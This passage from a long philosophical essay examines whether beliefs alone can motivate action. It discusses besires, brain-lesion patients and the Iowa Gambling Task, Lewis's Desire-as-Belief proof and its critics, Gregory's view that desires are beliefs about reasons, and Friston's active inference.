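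Smith says only that beliefs and desires *tend* to behave in these ways, and something can have a tendency without showing it. Sugar is soluble even when it does not dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Law thinks this reply does not help with the illusion, because we have no reason to think the belief tends to disappear. Gibbons considers a simpler proposal, that desires dispose people to act and beliefs do not. This may well be true, but it is the Humean theory itself, so Smith cannot use it as a premise.

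Others explain direction of fit by how beliefs and desires ought to behave, as Alex Gregory does in *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012). A belief ought to change when the evidence goes against it, whereas learning that there is no cake is no reason to stop wanting cake. Law accepts this difference but denies that it prevents one state from being both a belief and a desire. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage to believe it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. These are different kinds of reason, so both can apply to one state. Similarly, a single state might be judged by evidence, as beliefs are, and by moral and prudential standards, as desires are.

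A deeper problem is that no single notion of direction of fit supports both premises. Premise 2 is plausible if a state the world must fit is just one that gets an agent to change the world. But then the woman's belief that she ought to buy milk might be such a state, if it can get her to go to the shop, and premise 3 needs a defence. If we instead define these states so that no belief can be one, premise 3 is safe, but an opponent who thinks a belief can give someone a goal has no reason to grant premise 2.

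Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire". Moral judgements are the usual candidates, because they seem both to be about how things are and to move people. Smith argued that besires are impossible, since one state cannot both disappear and persist in response to the same perception. Holton replies that this confuses two contents. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, which is different from wanting racism to no longer be wrong. Her state could therefore disappear if she became convinced that racism was not wrong, but persist and move her to act when she sees how much racism there is. Holton concludes that Smith can only appeal to simplicity, on the grounds that besires explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires don't.

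Smith has a better argument from depression, which can take away a person's motivation without changing her beliefs. If a depressed woman's judgement that she should visit her mother were a besire, she could not lose the motivation to visit and keep the judgement. A defender of besires can reply that she has lost the besire and now has an ordinary belief with the same content. But the defender must then explain why two different kinds of state would make her say the same things and draw the same inferences.

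The answer also depends on how broadly we use the word "desire". If a desire is any state that disposes an agent to bring something about, then every action involves one, and a belief that moved someone by itself would count as a desire too. Holton warns Smith against winning the argument by defining desire this broadly. The theory's interesting claim is that the state that moves us is always something other than a belief and, in stronger versions, that beliefs alone never produce that state.

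### Desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel imagined someone who doesn't want something today but believes she will want it tomorrow. In Gibbons's version, she doesn't want milk tonight, but she buys it now because she will want some tomorrow and won't want to fetch it in the morning. We can say that she wanted to buy it, since that is what she set out to do. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel held that the belief about tomorrow can produce a desire of this kind without any earlier desire. Philosophers call desires that come from reasoning "motivated", in contrast to desires like hunger that come over us.

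Smith replies that the agent has a normative reason to buy milk but not a motivating one. Gibbons rightly finds this puzzling, because on Smith's own account normative reasons are facts about what would be desirable, whereas her belief could be false. If she wakes up wanting juice, the belief will still explain why she went to the shop.

Smith's three premises imply only that a desire is present when someone acts, and leave open where it came from. Smith thinks Hume was right about the nature of motivation, but in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he defended a view on which judgements can produce desires. As Holton summarises it, to judge an action good is to judge that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational, and rational agents come to desire what they judge good in this sense. This view fits Smith's theory of motivation, but it gives reason far more power than Hume allowed.

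Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, therefore defends a stronger theory. He agrees that every action needs a desire, and adds that reasoning can change what a person desires only if a desire is already among its premises. He calls this principle "Desire Out? Desire In!". He claims only that it is true of human beings, and thinks that other kinds of agent might work differently.

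Stephen Darwall had already described what looks like a human counterexample. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and knows only vaguely that some people are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from lung disease, earn low wages and face violent and illegal efforts by their employers to keep out unions. The film shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks her vivid awareness of the workers' situation moved her, and that she need not have had any general desire to relieve suffering beforehand.

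Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock is evidence that she already wanted other people not to suffer. Besides producing actions, desires direct a person's attention and make her feel pleasure or displeasure when she learns that something she wants is more or less likely than she thought. Someone who wants other people not to suffer will be dismayed to learn how much they do. Roberta's desire had not shown itself before because nothing in her sheltered life had triggered it. Sinhababu compares it with his own wish that his mother not come to harm, which he seldom thinks about because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe.

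His main argument is that this explanation is simpler. Both sides accept that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and that reasoning neither creates nor removes them. If desires of the same general kind also explain Roberta's case, we don't need a second source of motivation. Simplicity is a fair way to choose between theories that explain the evidence equally well, but Roberta's story has too little detail to show that these do. Her dismay shows that she cared about suffering while she watched the film, but it doesn't show that she cared before. Pigden's man in front of the television had no standing desire for beer, only a disposition to want one when he heard of it, and Roberta may have had a similar disposition to care about suffering when she saw it. If she already had the desire, it should have shown in other ways, such as relief at hearing that a distant famine had ended, and Darwall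 doesn't mention any.

Sinhababu also imagines Pinkerton, a man with a sadistic streak who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton watches the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly and looks for a summer job helping management to break the union. So vivid awareness of the facts does not fully explain what Roberta did. But an opponent can explain the difference without appealing to desires, by saying that Roberta judged the workers' suffering to be bad and Pinkerton did not. Sinhababu allows in a footnote that his opponents may use the example with whatever mental states they think motivate people.

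### Beliefs about what is good

Michael Huemer, in *Moral Motivation*, thinks that Humeans have generalised from the wrong examples. Suppose you are at a station and believe that the train for the airport is about to leave. Whether you get on also depends on whether you want to reach the airport or avoid it. Most beliefs are like this, but the belief that going to the airport would be *good* does favour getting on the train. Huemer concludes that what holds for descriptive beliefs may not hold for evaluative ones.

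He is right that examples like the train cannot settle the matter. But his point about evaluative beliefs concerns their content, and the dispute is about their effects. A guidebook that recommends the airport also singles out a course of action, and a reader can accept the recommendation without going anywhere. Whether someone who believes that going would be good is thereby moved to go is a further question. (Decision theorists have a separate argument, based on how credences and desires change with new evidence, that such a belief cannot stand in for a desire.)

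Huemer also appeals to experience. People sometimes want to do something but refrain because they judge it unjust or unwise, and we would not ordinarily call that judgement a desire. Sinhababu discusses such a case, in which a teacher has promised to return his students' papers the next day, and friends invite him to a party just as he sits down to grade them. He stays in and tells himself that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu explains the difference by distinguishing positive desires from aversions. The thought of the party excites the teacher, while the thought of facing his students without their papers makes him anxious. Someone who moves away from a swarm of bees feels the same sort of anxiety, which can be explained without a moral belief.

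This accounts well for how the teacher feels, but it leaves open why he is averse to breaking his promise. If he is averse because he believes that breaking it would be wrong, Huemer can say that his motivation comes from the belief after all. It would help to find people who share everyone else's beliefs about right and wrong but are not moved by them.

### Patients who know better

Some researchers think that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex come close to this. The region lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review studies of such damage and describe early patients whose judgement and behaviour had become terrible, although standard tests found little or nothing wrong with their intellect. Neurologists in the 1970s called the condition "pseudopsychopathy".

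The best-known patient is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Blair and Cipolotti note in *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) that he had been a successful professional until he developed a tumour in this region. Surgeons removed it when he was 35. He later lost his jobs, his savings and two marriages, and could take hours to decide where to eat, though he still did well on intelligence tests.

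In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how social life works. They described social situations to him and asked him to think of possible responses, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. This is good evidence that he could still use his social knowledge when asked, but it comes from a single patient, and all the situations were hypothetical. Damasio later reported that EVR, after producing a long list of options, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

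*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes a gambling task that brought the problem into the laboratory. Players get a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose cards from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Each card from decks A and B pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Each card from decks C and D pays only $50, but the penalties total $250 in every ten cards, for a net gain of $250.

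In the 1997 study, ten healthy people and six patients played this game. The experimenters periodically asked the players what they knew about it, and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, in the five seconds before each choice. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to prefer the good ones and to sweat when about to choose from the bad ones. They typically had a hunch by about the fiftieth card and a clear idea by about the eightieth. The patients showed no such response before risky choices and kept playing badly. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

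Bechara and colleagues explain these results with Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. On this view, people learn to associate bodily and emotional signals with the expected outcomes of their options, and these signals help them choose. The patients still have the knowledge, but the damage has deprived them of the signals.

In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players only, without measuring skin conductance. They got the same results when they asked the original questions, but more searching questions showed that most players knew a lot about the game, and knew it earlier than the 1997 study suggested. So the players may have chosen well because they knew which decks were better, rather than because of a bodily signal that came before any knowledge. Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients have trouble reversing what they have learned. The bad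 decks pay twice as much per card, so players may come to like them early and then have to change their minds.

Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether or not the player also has conscious knowledge. They add that a failure to reverse a habit does not explain why patients who understand the game still choose badly. Maia and McClelland tested no patients, so their results do not bear directly on that finding, but they weaken the case that healthy people choose well before they know why.

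The three patients who could say which decks would lose them money still chose from those decks, which supports the claim that factual beliefs don't move people by themselves. Maia and McClelland's healthy players also reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. But three patients is a very small sample, and their behavior is also hard to explain on a simple Humean theory. They presumably wanted to win and believed that the good decks were the way to do it, and on that theory this desire and belief should have been enough to make them choose the good decks.

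A Humean can answer that a stronger desire for $100 now outweighed the desire to finish ahead. That fits what else we know about how the patients play. They leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but they return to it sooner and more often, and one analysis found that the latest result guides their choices more than the whole run of results does. So they have not stopped caring about gains and losses. The damage seems to have changed how much more distant consequences count. (Experiments on animals separate knowledge from value more cleanly, because researchers can change what a food is worth to an animal without changing what it knows about getting the food.)

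### Do the patients judge what is right without being moved?

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, used these patients to argue against internalism, the view that anyone who believes an action is right is necessarily motivated, at least to some extent, to do it. She argues that this view is false if it applies to everyone who holds a moral belief, because the patients have normal moral beliefs but are not inclined to act on them. Internalists could weaken the view, for instance by saying only that a fully rational person would be moved, but it would then imply little about actual people.

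One reply is that when the patients call something wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong, like Flew's outsider who reports what others call promising. Another is that they are motivated, but not strongly enough to act. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies answers a different objection, from Michael Cholbi. Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and reason well with them, but doubts that they believe the moral statements they reason from. They may only be supposing that the statements are true, as someone might work out what follows if slavery is wrong.

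Roskies points out that the patients also answer direct questions. Nobody can work out whether selling people is wrong from "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them" without first taking a view on slavery. The patients give the same answers as everyone else, so they must accept more than conditional statements. Cholbi could insist that people who really held these beliefs would act on them, but this assumes the connection between belief and action that the patients call into question.

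He also argues that the patients have difficulty interpreting other people's minds and may therefore be wrong about their own. Roskies replies that the research shows only that they have trouble recognising emotions, which is a much narrower problem. Besides, people can know that they believe something without having grounds to attribute the belief to anyone else. Fermat knew that he believed his last theorem when he had no reason to think anyone else did.

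Roskies has the stronger argument in this exchange, but there is also evidence that the damage affects judgement. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with this damage, 9 with damage higher up and towards the side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy people. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the healthy group at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six ventromedial patients, who were unusually willing to approve of a repellent act, such as killing one person to save several, but judged other kinds of dilemma normally.

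These findings matter because internalism is about what a person judges he himself ought to do. A patient may know that people should apologise when they have hurt someone, yet fail to notice that his colleague looks hurt. He then never judges that *he* should apologise, so we cannot learn from his failure to apologise whether such judgements motivate. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask patients what they ought to do at the moment of choosing, much as the gambling study asked them which decks were bad.

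If Roskies is right about even a few patients, moral beliefs do not necessarily motivate. That would count heavily against the idea that moral judgements are besires, and it would undermine the argument from motivation to non-cognitivism, which needs internalism as a premise. But it would not show that beliefs about value never move anyone by themselves. Roskies suggests that the damage breaks a pathway by which thinking about moral statements normally activates the brain's emotional and motivational systems. In a healthy person, that pathway might connect a belief about what is right to an existing desire to do right, as Sinhababu would say, or let the belief produce a new desire without any earlier one, as Nagel would say. A patient who had lost the pathway would behave the same way in either case.

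## Can a belief that something is good take the place of a desire?

Cases of brain damage cannot settle whether a belief about value can produce a desire by itself. The philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, instead asked what a perfectly rational agent would be like. If such an agent always wanted things exactly as much as it believed them to be good, its beliefs would determine its desires, and desire would no longer seem to be a separate ingredient of action. Lewis set out to prove that no rational agent could be like this.

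Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (first published in 1988), offers his opponents an example. A university department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and cooperative. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. The opponents think that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, meaning that you enjoy the thought of satisfying them, while others are cold, and that you have a cold desire to hire the best candidate. This is much the same as Hume's answer about calm passions, and just as hard to test. The proof doesn't depend on this reply.

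### The proposal in numbers

In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis reads Hume as if he had said that belief is the slave of desire. Put more exactly, our actions serve our values according to our credences. Lewis takes his mathematics from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has a credence P(A) and a value V(A) for each proposition A, where a proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as that it will rain tomorrow. V(A) measures how much the agent wants A to be true. Like expected utility, it is a weighted average, here of the values of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true:

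V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

The sum runs over a set of possibilities S, exactly one of which is the case.

The Desire-as-Belief thesis adds that, for every proposition A and every rational agent,

V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis assumes for simplicity that A is either good or not, with no degrees of goodness, and that values run from 0 to 1. An agent who is 90% sure that a new hospital would be good then wants it with a strength of 0.9. Lewis doesn't say what goodness is, so his opponents can use any account they like. The equation has to keep holding as the agent learns new things, since otherwise it would hold only by coincidence. If it does, anything that makes her surer that the hospital would be good also makes her want it more, and no further desire seems necessary to explain why she campaigns for it.

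### Lewis's proof

In 1996 Lewis gave a simpler proof than his first. Suppose the thesis is true and the agent learns that A is true. By the usual rule for updating, her new credence that A is good should be her old credence that A is good given A, written P(A is good | A). By the thesis, this is also her new value for A.

Lewis now assumes that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Later writers call this assumption Invariance. Since V(A) was P(A is good) before she learned A, and is P(A is good | A) afterwards, it follows that

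P(A is good) = P(A is good | A)

"A is good" has to be independent of A, so the agent learns nothing about whether A is good by finding out whether A is true.

Jeffrey's formula makes Invariance plausible. The weights in the average are already conditional on A, so learning A doesn't change them. Learning A could change V(A) only if it changed the agent's mind about the value of some particular way for A to come true. Lewis argues that this cannot happen if we describe each possibility completely, including what is good in it. He asks how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to be in agony forever. He answers that it would be very good, because pain is good by stipulation. His actual opinion that pain is bad makes him think the case extremely improbable but doesn't affect its value.

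But ordinary learning destroys the independence. Let A be the proposition that the council will build a bridge. The agent's credence in A is 0.5, and her credence that the bridge would be good is 0.6 whether or not the council builds it. A reliable friend at the council then tells her, "Either they're building it, or it would be good if they did." This rules out one of the four possibilities, that the council won't build the bridge and it wouldn't be good. She then scales up her credences in the other three so that they sum to 1.

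| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Built, and not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Not built, but would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge would be good has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. But her credence that it would be good *given that the council builds it* is still 0.6 (0.375 divided by 0.625), so whether the bridge would be good is no longer independent of whether the council builds it. According to the thesis, she now wants the bridge with a strength of 0.75. If she then sees the builders at work, her credence that it is good drops to 0.6. The thesis implies that her desire drops too, but Invariance requires it to stay at 0.75.

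She can't keep the thesis, Invariance and the updating rule together, and Lewis gives up the thesis. It wouldn't help to say that desires only roughly match beliefs about goodness, or are proportional to them. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that new evidence can make the two probabilities differ widely, in either direction.

### How good, rather than how likely to be good

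A simpler objection to the equation doesn't depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, imagine that you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire to save her is already close to the maximum of 1. But anyone who had pulled Ann out of the water would still go to great lengths to save Bob. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save only Ann, and no probability can be twice as high as one that is close to 1. If you were 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure that saving both would be, the thesis implies that you would want to save both only about 5% more.

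"Twice as much" here means that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving both friends or neither. The example also works against a version of the thesis that Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek consider in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). That version uses causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Lewis's proof does not apply to that version, but the version still allows only two levels of goodness.

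John Broome had already proposed a remedy. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the probability that A is good with the amount of good to expect if A is true:

V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

Suppose that if the council builds the bridge, the world will be good to degree 10 with probability 0.6 and to degree 0 with probability 0.4. The value of the bridge is then 6. Neither the friend's tip nor seeing the builders changes this value, because both leave the probabilities *given that the council builds it* as they were. Lewis's problem therefore doesn't arise. Saving two friends can also be twice as good as saving one, because goodness comes in degrees.

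Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this formula. The two sides disagree about what makes one world better than another, which Humeans think ultimately depends on people's desires. I think Broome is right, but for the same reason the formula can't help the opponents much. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's own equation once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. The degrees of goodness play the same role as the utilities of salt and fruit at the fork, and the formula doesn't settle whether they come from the agent's beliefs or its desires.

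### Does learning that something is true change how much you want it?

Bradley and Stefánsson think that Lewis's proof fails in any case, because Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey gives a tautology, such as "either the train will be on time or it won't", a constant value, usually 0, since learning that it is true is no news at all. But a tautology's value is also the average of the values of its two halves:

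P(on time) × V(on time) + P(late) × V(late) = 0

Suppose a passenger always values being on time 100 more than being late. If each has a probability of 0.5, their values are 50 and −50. If she becomes 99% sure that the train will be on time, they become 1 and −99. Once she is certain, the value of being on time is 0. She would have paid to make the train run on time when she was unsure, but she won't once she knows that it will. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire what they do not already have.

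This is a good account of wanting something to happen, but it fits awkwardly with the thesis Bradley and Stefánsson defend against Lewis. A mother who learns that her child has recovered stops hoping for the recovery, but she does not become less sure that it is good. If V(A) falls when she hears the news, and V(A) equals her credence that A is good, then that credence must fall too. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change. She still ranks worlds in which the child recovers above worlds in which he doesn't, and the new numbers represent the same ranking from a different zero point. For the same reason, they let the worlds that count as "good to degree i" in Broome's formula change as the agent learns things.

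That answer is consistent, but "good" now means something like "better than I was expecting". Someone who uses the word in its ordinary sense can keep the values of worlds fixed and let the value of the tautology rise and fall with the news, and Invariance will then hold. Bradley and Stefánsson allow that a non-standard reading of Jeffrey's theory could do this. Stefánsson also notes, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, that Jeffrey assumed Invariance, or something close to it. So Lewis's proof still seems to be a problem for the people it was aimed at, who think that a belief about what is good, in the ordinary sense, determines what a rational agent wants.

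### Letting "good" vary with the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but try to avoid its conclusion. Lewis assumes that "the bridge would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the friend's tip. If what the sentence expresses depends partly on the agent's state of mind, her credence in the old proposition may rise to 0.75 without violating the thesis, because the thesis now concerns a different proposition.

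Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. Whatever value an agent gives to A, there will usually be some proposition that she believes to exactly that degree, but that is no reason to call it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics do make goodness or rightness depend on the agent. In one of these, which G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls a thing good is expressing the belief that she approves of it. A familiar objection is that two people who argue about whether the bridge is good would then only be reporting their own attitudes, and would not really disagree. Hájek and Pettit answer that if both assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to argue about.

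The proof does not rule out subjectivism, but subjectivism gives the anti-Humean very little support. A belief that I approve of the bridge matches my approval because it is about my approval. If I stopped approving, the belief would be false and could hardly take the place of my approval.

Their second example is more promising. Many consequentialists think that the right act for a person is the one with the most expected good, given her credences. So what is right for her changes with her credences, even if what is good stays the same. A belief that an act is right in this sense is not about her desires, so it would be a real discovery if rational people always wanted to do what they believed was right. But Hájek and Pettit claim only that Lewis's proof doesn't rule this out, and they don't argue that it is true.

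Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts Invariance and finds the mistake in the table of four possibilities. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that its opposite would be, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. The value of a tautology is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities, which is simply P(H). Now suppose the agent learns A. For her, A has become as certain as a tautology, so its value is her new credence in H, which is P(H | A). By Invariance, that was its value all along. The thesis therefore implies that

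P(A is good) = P(H | A)

On Campbell's view, a credence that the bridge is good is a conditional credence that things will be good given that the council builds it. Lewis was therefore wrong, on this view, to treat "the bridge would be good" as a separate fact with its own probability in the table. Since the credence is already conditional on A, learning A doesn't change it, and the independence that Lewis's proof requires cannot fail.

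Lewis could have answered with his earlier work on "if" sentences, where he argued that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a given conditional probability. If he was right, the proposition "A is good", in Campbell's sense, does not exist, and the thesis fails for another reason. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that the earlier results are controversial.

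He also considers Lewis's reply to a similar proposal by Huw Price. Lewis did not dispute the mathematics of V(A) = P(G | A), where G says that something objectively good happens. But if G is the same for everyone, then rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting credences must all want the same things. Lewis called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", since his opponents did not mean to claim that much. On this proposal, the two agents at the fork, who agreed about the paths but valued salt and fruit differently, could not both be rational.

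Campbell avoids this result by letting H differ from one agent to another. Two rational agents can then share every credence and still want different things, because each evaluates outcomes by a different H. But their beliefs no longer explain this difference, so something else about each agent has to determine which proposition is its H. That looks very much like what a Humean means by a desire.

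### What the thesis would not settle

Bradley and Stefánsson think the thesis would not settle the dispute between Hume and his opponents, whether it is true or false. It concerns what rationality requires, not what desires are made of, and a Humean such as Smith can accept such a requirement. Someone who had the belief without the desire would be irrational, but she could exist, so the belief and the desire would still be different states. And if the exact equation is false, beliefs about what is good might still produce desires in some less regular way.

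They seem right about this. If an agent's one basic desire were for whatever is good, its other desires would follow its beliefs about goodness perfectly, but only because of that basic desire. Hume could accept all of this.

Lewis also thought that the thesis would support objective ethics. He reasoned that if there are propositions about what is good, some of them are presumably true. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that they might all be false, or might have no definite truth value. Besides, "A is good" could mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Many people who think that value depends on us would accept that a rational agent wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis's proof works, it refutes that claim too, so it is as much a problem for them as for those who think value is objective.

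### Gregory's theory that desires are beliefs about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory makes a bolder claim than the one Lewis attacked. He holds that everyone's desires are beliefs, not just that rational people's desires match certain beliefs. On his view, to want to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. If you want to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, you believe there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. Every desire is then a besire, because it should match the facts about your reasons and also disposes you to act.

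Gregory sets Lewis's proof aside because it doesn't directly apply to his view. He thinks the strength of a desire depends on how weighty the person believes the reason to be, not on how sure she is that there is one. He also identifies desires with beliefs about reasons rather than beliefs about goodness, because some people seem to want what is bad. Satan might want to do things because they are evil, but he presumably thinks he has reasons to do them.

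The view is attractive partly because it reconciles three claims that are hard to accept together: that judgements about what we have reason to do are beliefs, that they can motivate us, and that only desires can motivate us. It would also explain why people change what they want in response to evidence. Someone might talk you out of wanting to vote Conservative by showing you that there are no good reasons to. If you were offered a spare plane ticket to China, you would decide whether you wanted it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. A Humean can explain much of this by saying that you already wanted good food and fine sights. In his 2021 book *Desire as Belief*, Gregory replies that many desires, such as the desire for health, are not clearly for a means or for an end, and that reasoning can change these too.

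Gregory answers the objection that hunger is a desire we have whatever we believe by distinguishing the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they aren't hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. The feeling is not a belief, but we usually believe that it is a reason to eat, and in Gregory's view that belief is the desire.

Weakness of will seems to show that people can believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. Sally, for example, knows that she has excellent reasons to give up smoking, but she carries on. Gregory replies that she does want to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but that her desire fails to motivate her. He compares desire to beer, which can make people drunk but does not always do so. An ambiguity in the phrase "doesn't want to" explains some other cases. Gregory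 (2022) imagines Sarah, who says that there are good reasons for her to give to charity but that she doesn't want to. She may mean that she wants *not* to, in which case she has both a desire to give and a conflicting desire not to.

Addiction raises the opposite problem. Amy, who has taken heroin for years, believes she has very little reason to take it but craves it intensely. Gregory suggests that her weak desire may motivate her more strongly than it should, or that a primitive drive, which is not a desire, compels her. She may also have a genuine desire to avoid withdrawal. He thinks the best explanation may combine all three.

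These answers make the theory consistent, but each explains part of motivation by something other than desire. If Sally and a woman who successfully gives up smoking both believe they have strong reasons to stop, then on Gregory's view they both want to stop, and something other than desire has to explain why only one of them succeeds. If Amy's craving is a drive, then a state that is not a belief can move a person to act. A Humean will say that "desire" always referred to these other things. Gregory has a fair case that his use of the word is closer to ordinary talk about wanting, but that doesn't show that beliefs can motivate action without them.

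A review of Gregory's book in the journal *Mind* adds a case that is harder to redescribe. Someone who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, her favourite treat. She knows that it is paint, that it would taste awful and that she has no reason to drink it, yet she feels drawn to it. Her attraction is more than thirst, because the creamy red liquid itself appeals to her. If this attraction is a desire, Gregory's theory implies that she believes she has a reason to drink the paint, even though she is convinced that she has none. The reviewer finds it implausible that she is so confused, and suggests that the paint merely *appears* worth drinking, as a stick in water appears bent to someone who knows it is straight.

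Gregory argues against treating desires as appearances. A trailer made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling to him, but he had heard that it was terrible and had little wish to see it. *The King's Speech* looked dull, but friends and critics praised it and he wanted to go. His desires followed his beliefs rather than how the films looked. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that the appearance view better explains how they respond. The films and the paint suggest that both views are partly right, since some desires disappear when we learn better and others don't. In *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024), Allan Hazlett defends the related idea that desires can be accurate or inaccurate. Gregory (2026) calls the book excellent in a review.

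Animals are another difficulty for Gregory, because a cat seems to want milk without having any beliefs about reasons. He thinks we could credit the cat with a very rough idea of a reason, just as we credit it with a rough idea of milk, or say that it has drives rather than desires. In his book he says that many animals have states that only resemble desires, because human desires respond to reasoning about means and ends in ways that theirs do not. On that view, a cat can go to the milk without either a desire or a belief about what it has reason to do, so something else in the cat must make the milk worth getting.

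## Can an agent act on predictions alone?

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, thinks a prediction could be what sends the cat to the milk. According to his theory, active inference, organisms act to make their predictions come true. Roughly, the cat predicts that it will be drinking milk and senses that it isn't. It can remove the mismatch by revising the prediction or by walking to the bowl. An agent like this might not need a separate signal for what is good or bad. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) asked whether adaptive behaviour requires reward at all, and concluded that the best way for an agent to behave corresponds to a set of prior beliefs about how events will unfold.

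In this theory, surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that an agent's model of the world gives to what the agent senses. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of about 2.30. An agent can't readily compute its surprise, but it can readily compute its free energy, which is never lower than its surprise. By keeping its free energy low, the agent therefore keeps its surprise low too.

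Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, complain that the usual explanation of behaviour in terms of value is circular. On that explanation, an animal behaves as it does because it maximises value, but value is whatever its behaviour maximises. They propose that a state is valuable to an agent to the extent that the agent's model predicts it. In one of their examples, a simulated car has to park partway up a hill but is too weak to drive straight there, so it must first climb the opposite slope to gather speed. They give the agent no reward, only a prior belief that it will end up stationary in the parking place, and it infers which actions would get it there.

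They also point out that prior beliefs can specify movements that a value function cannot, if the function gives each state a fixed value. An agent that always moved to a state of higher value could never move in a circle, because the state it started from would have to be worth more than itself. Yet walking and handwriting are full of circular movements. This is a good reason not to attach value only to single states, but a weaker reason to do without value, since an agent could also prefer one whole movement to another.

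### Risk and ambiguity

Later versions of the theory score each available action by its expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. The agent favours the action with the lowest score.

Risk is the difference between the outcomes the agent forecasts if it takes an action and the outcomes it "expects" in general. Let P(o | a) be its forecast probability of outcome o if it does a, and C(o) the probability with which it expects o. Then

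Risk(a) = Σ P(o | a) × ln [P(o | a) / C(o)]

The risk is zero when the forecast and the expectation match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Ambiguity is how uncertain an agent would still be about what it will observe if it knew the true state of the world. A thermometer that always reads correctly has an ambiguity of 0. One that shows "warm" or "cold" with equal probability, whatever the temperature, has an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible with two readings. The ambiguity of an action is the average ambiguity of the states it might lead to, weighted by how likely they are. Because agents avoid ambiguity, they tend to look where they can learn something from their senses.

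Suppose an agent expects warmth with a probability of 0.9 and cold with a probability of 0.1. If it stays where it is, it forecasts warmth with a probability of 0.2. If it moves, the probability is 0.8. The ambiguity is the same either way, so only the risks matter:

- Staying: 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1.36
- Moving: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.04

The agent moves. Now change only what it expects, and leave both forecasts alone.

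| Expected probability of warmth | Risk of staying | Risk of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.04 | Move |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Neither is better |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.36 | Stay |

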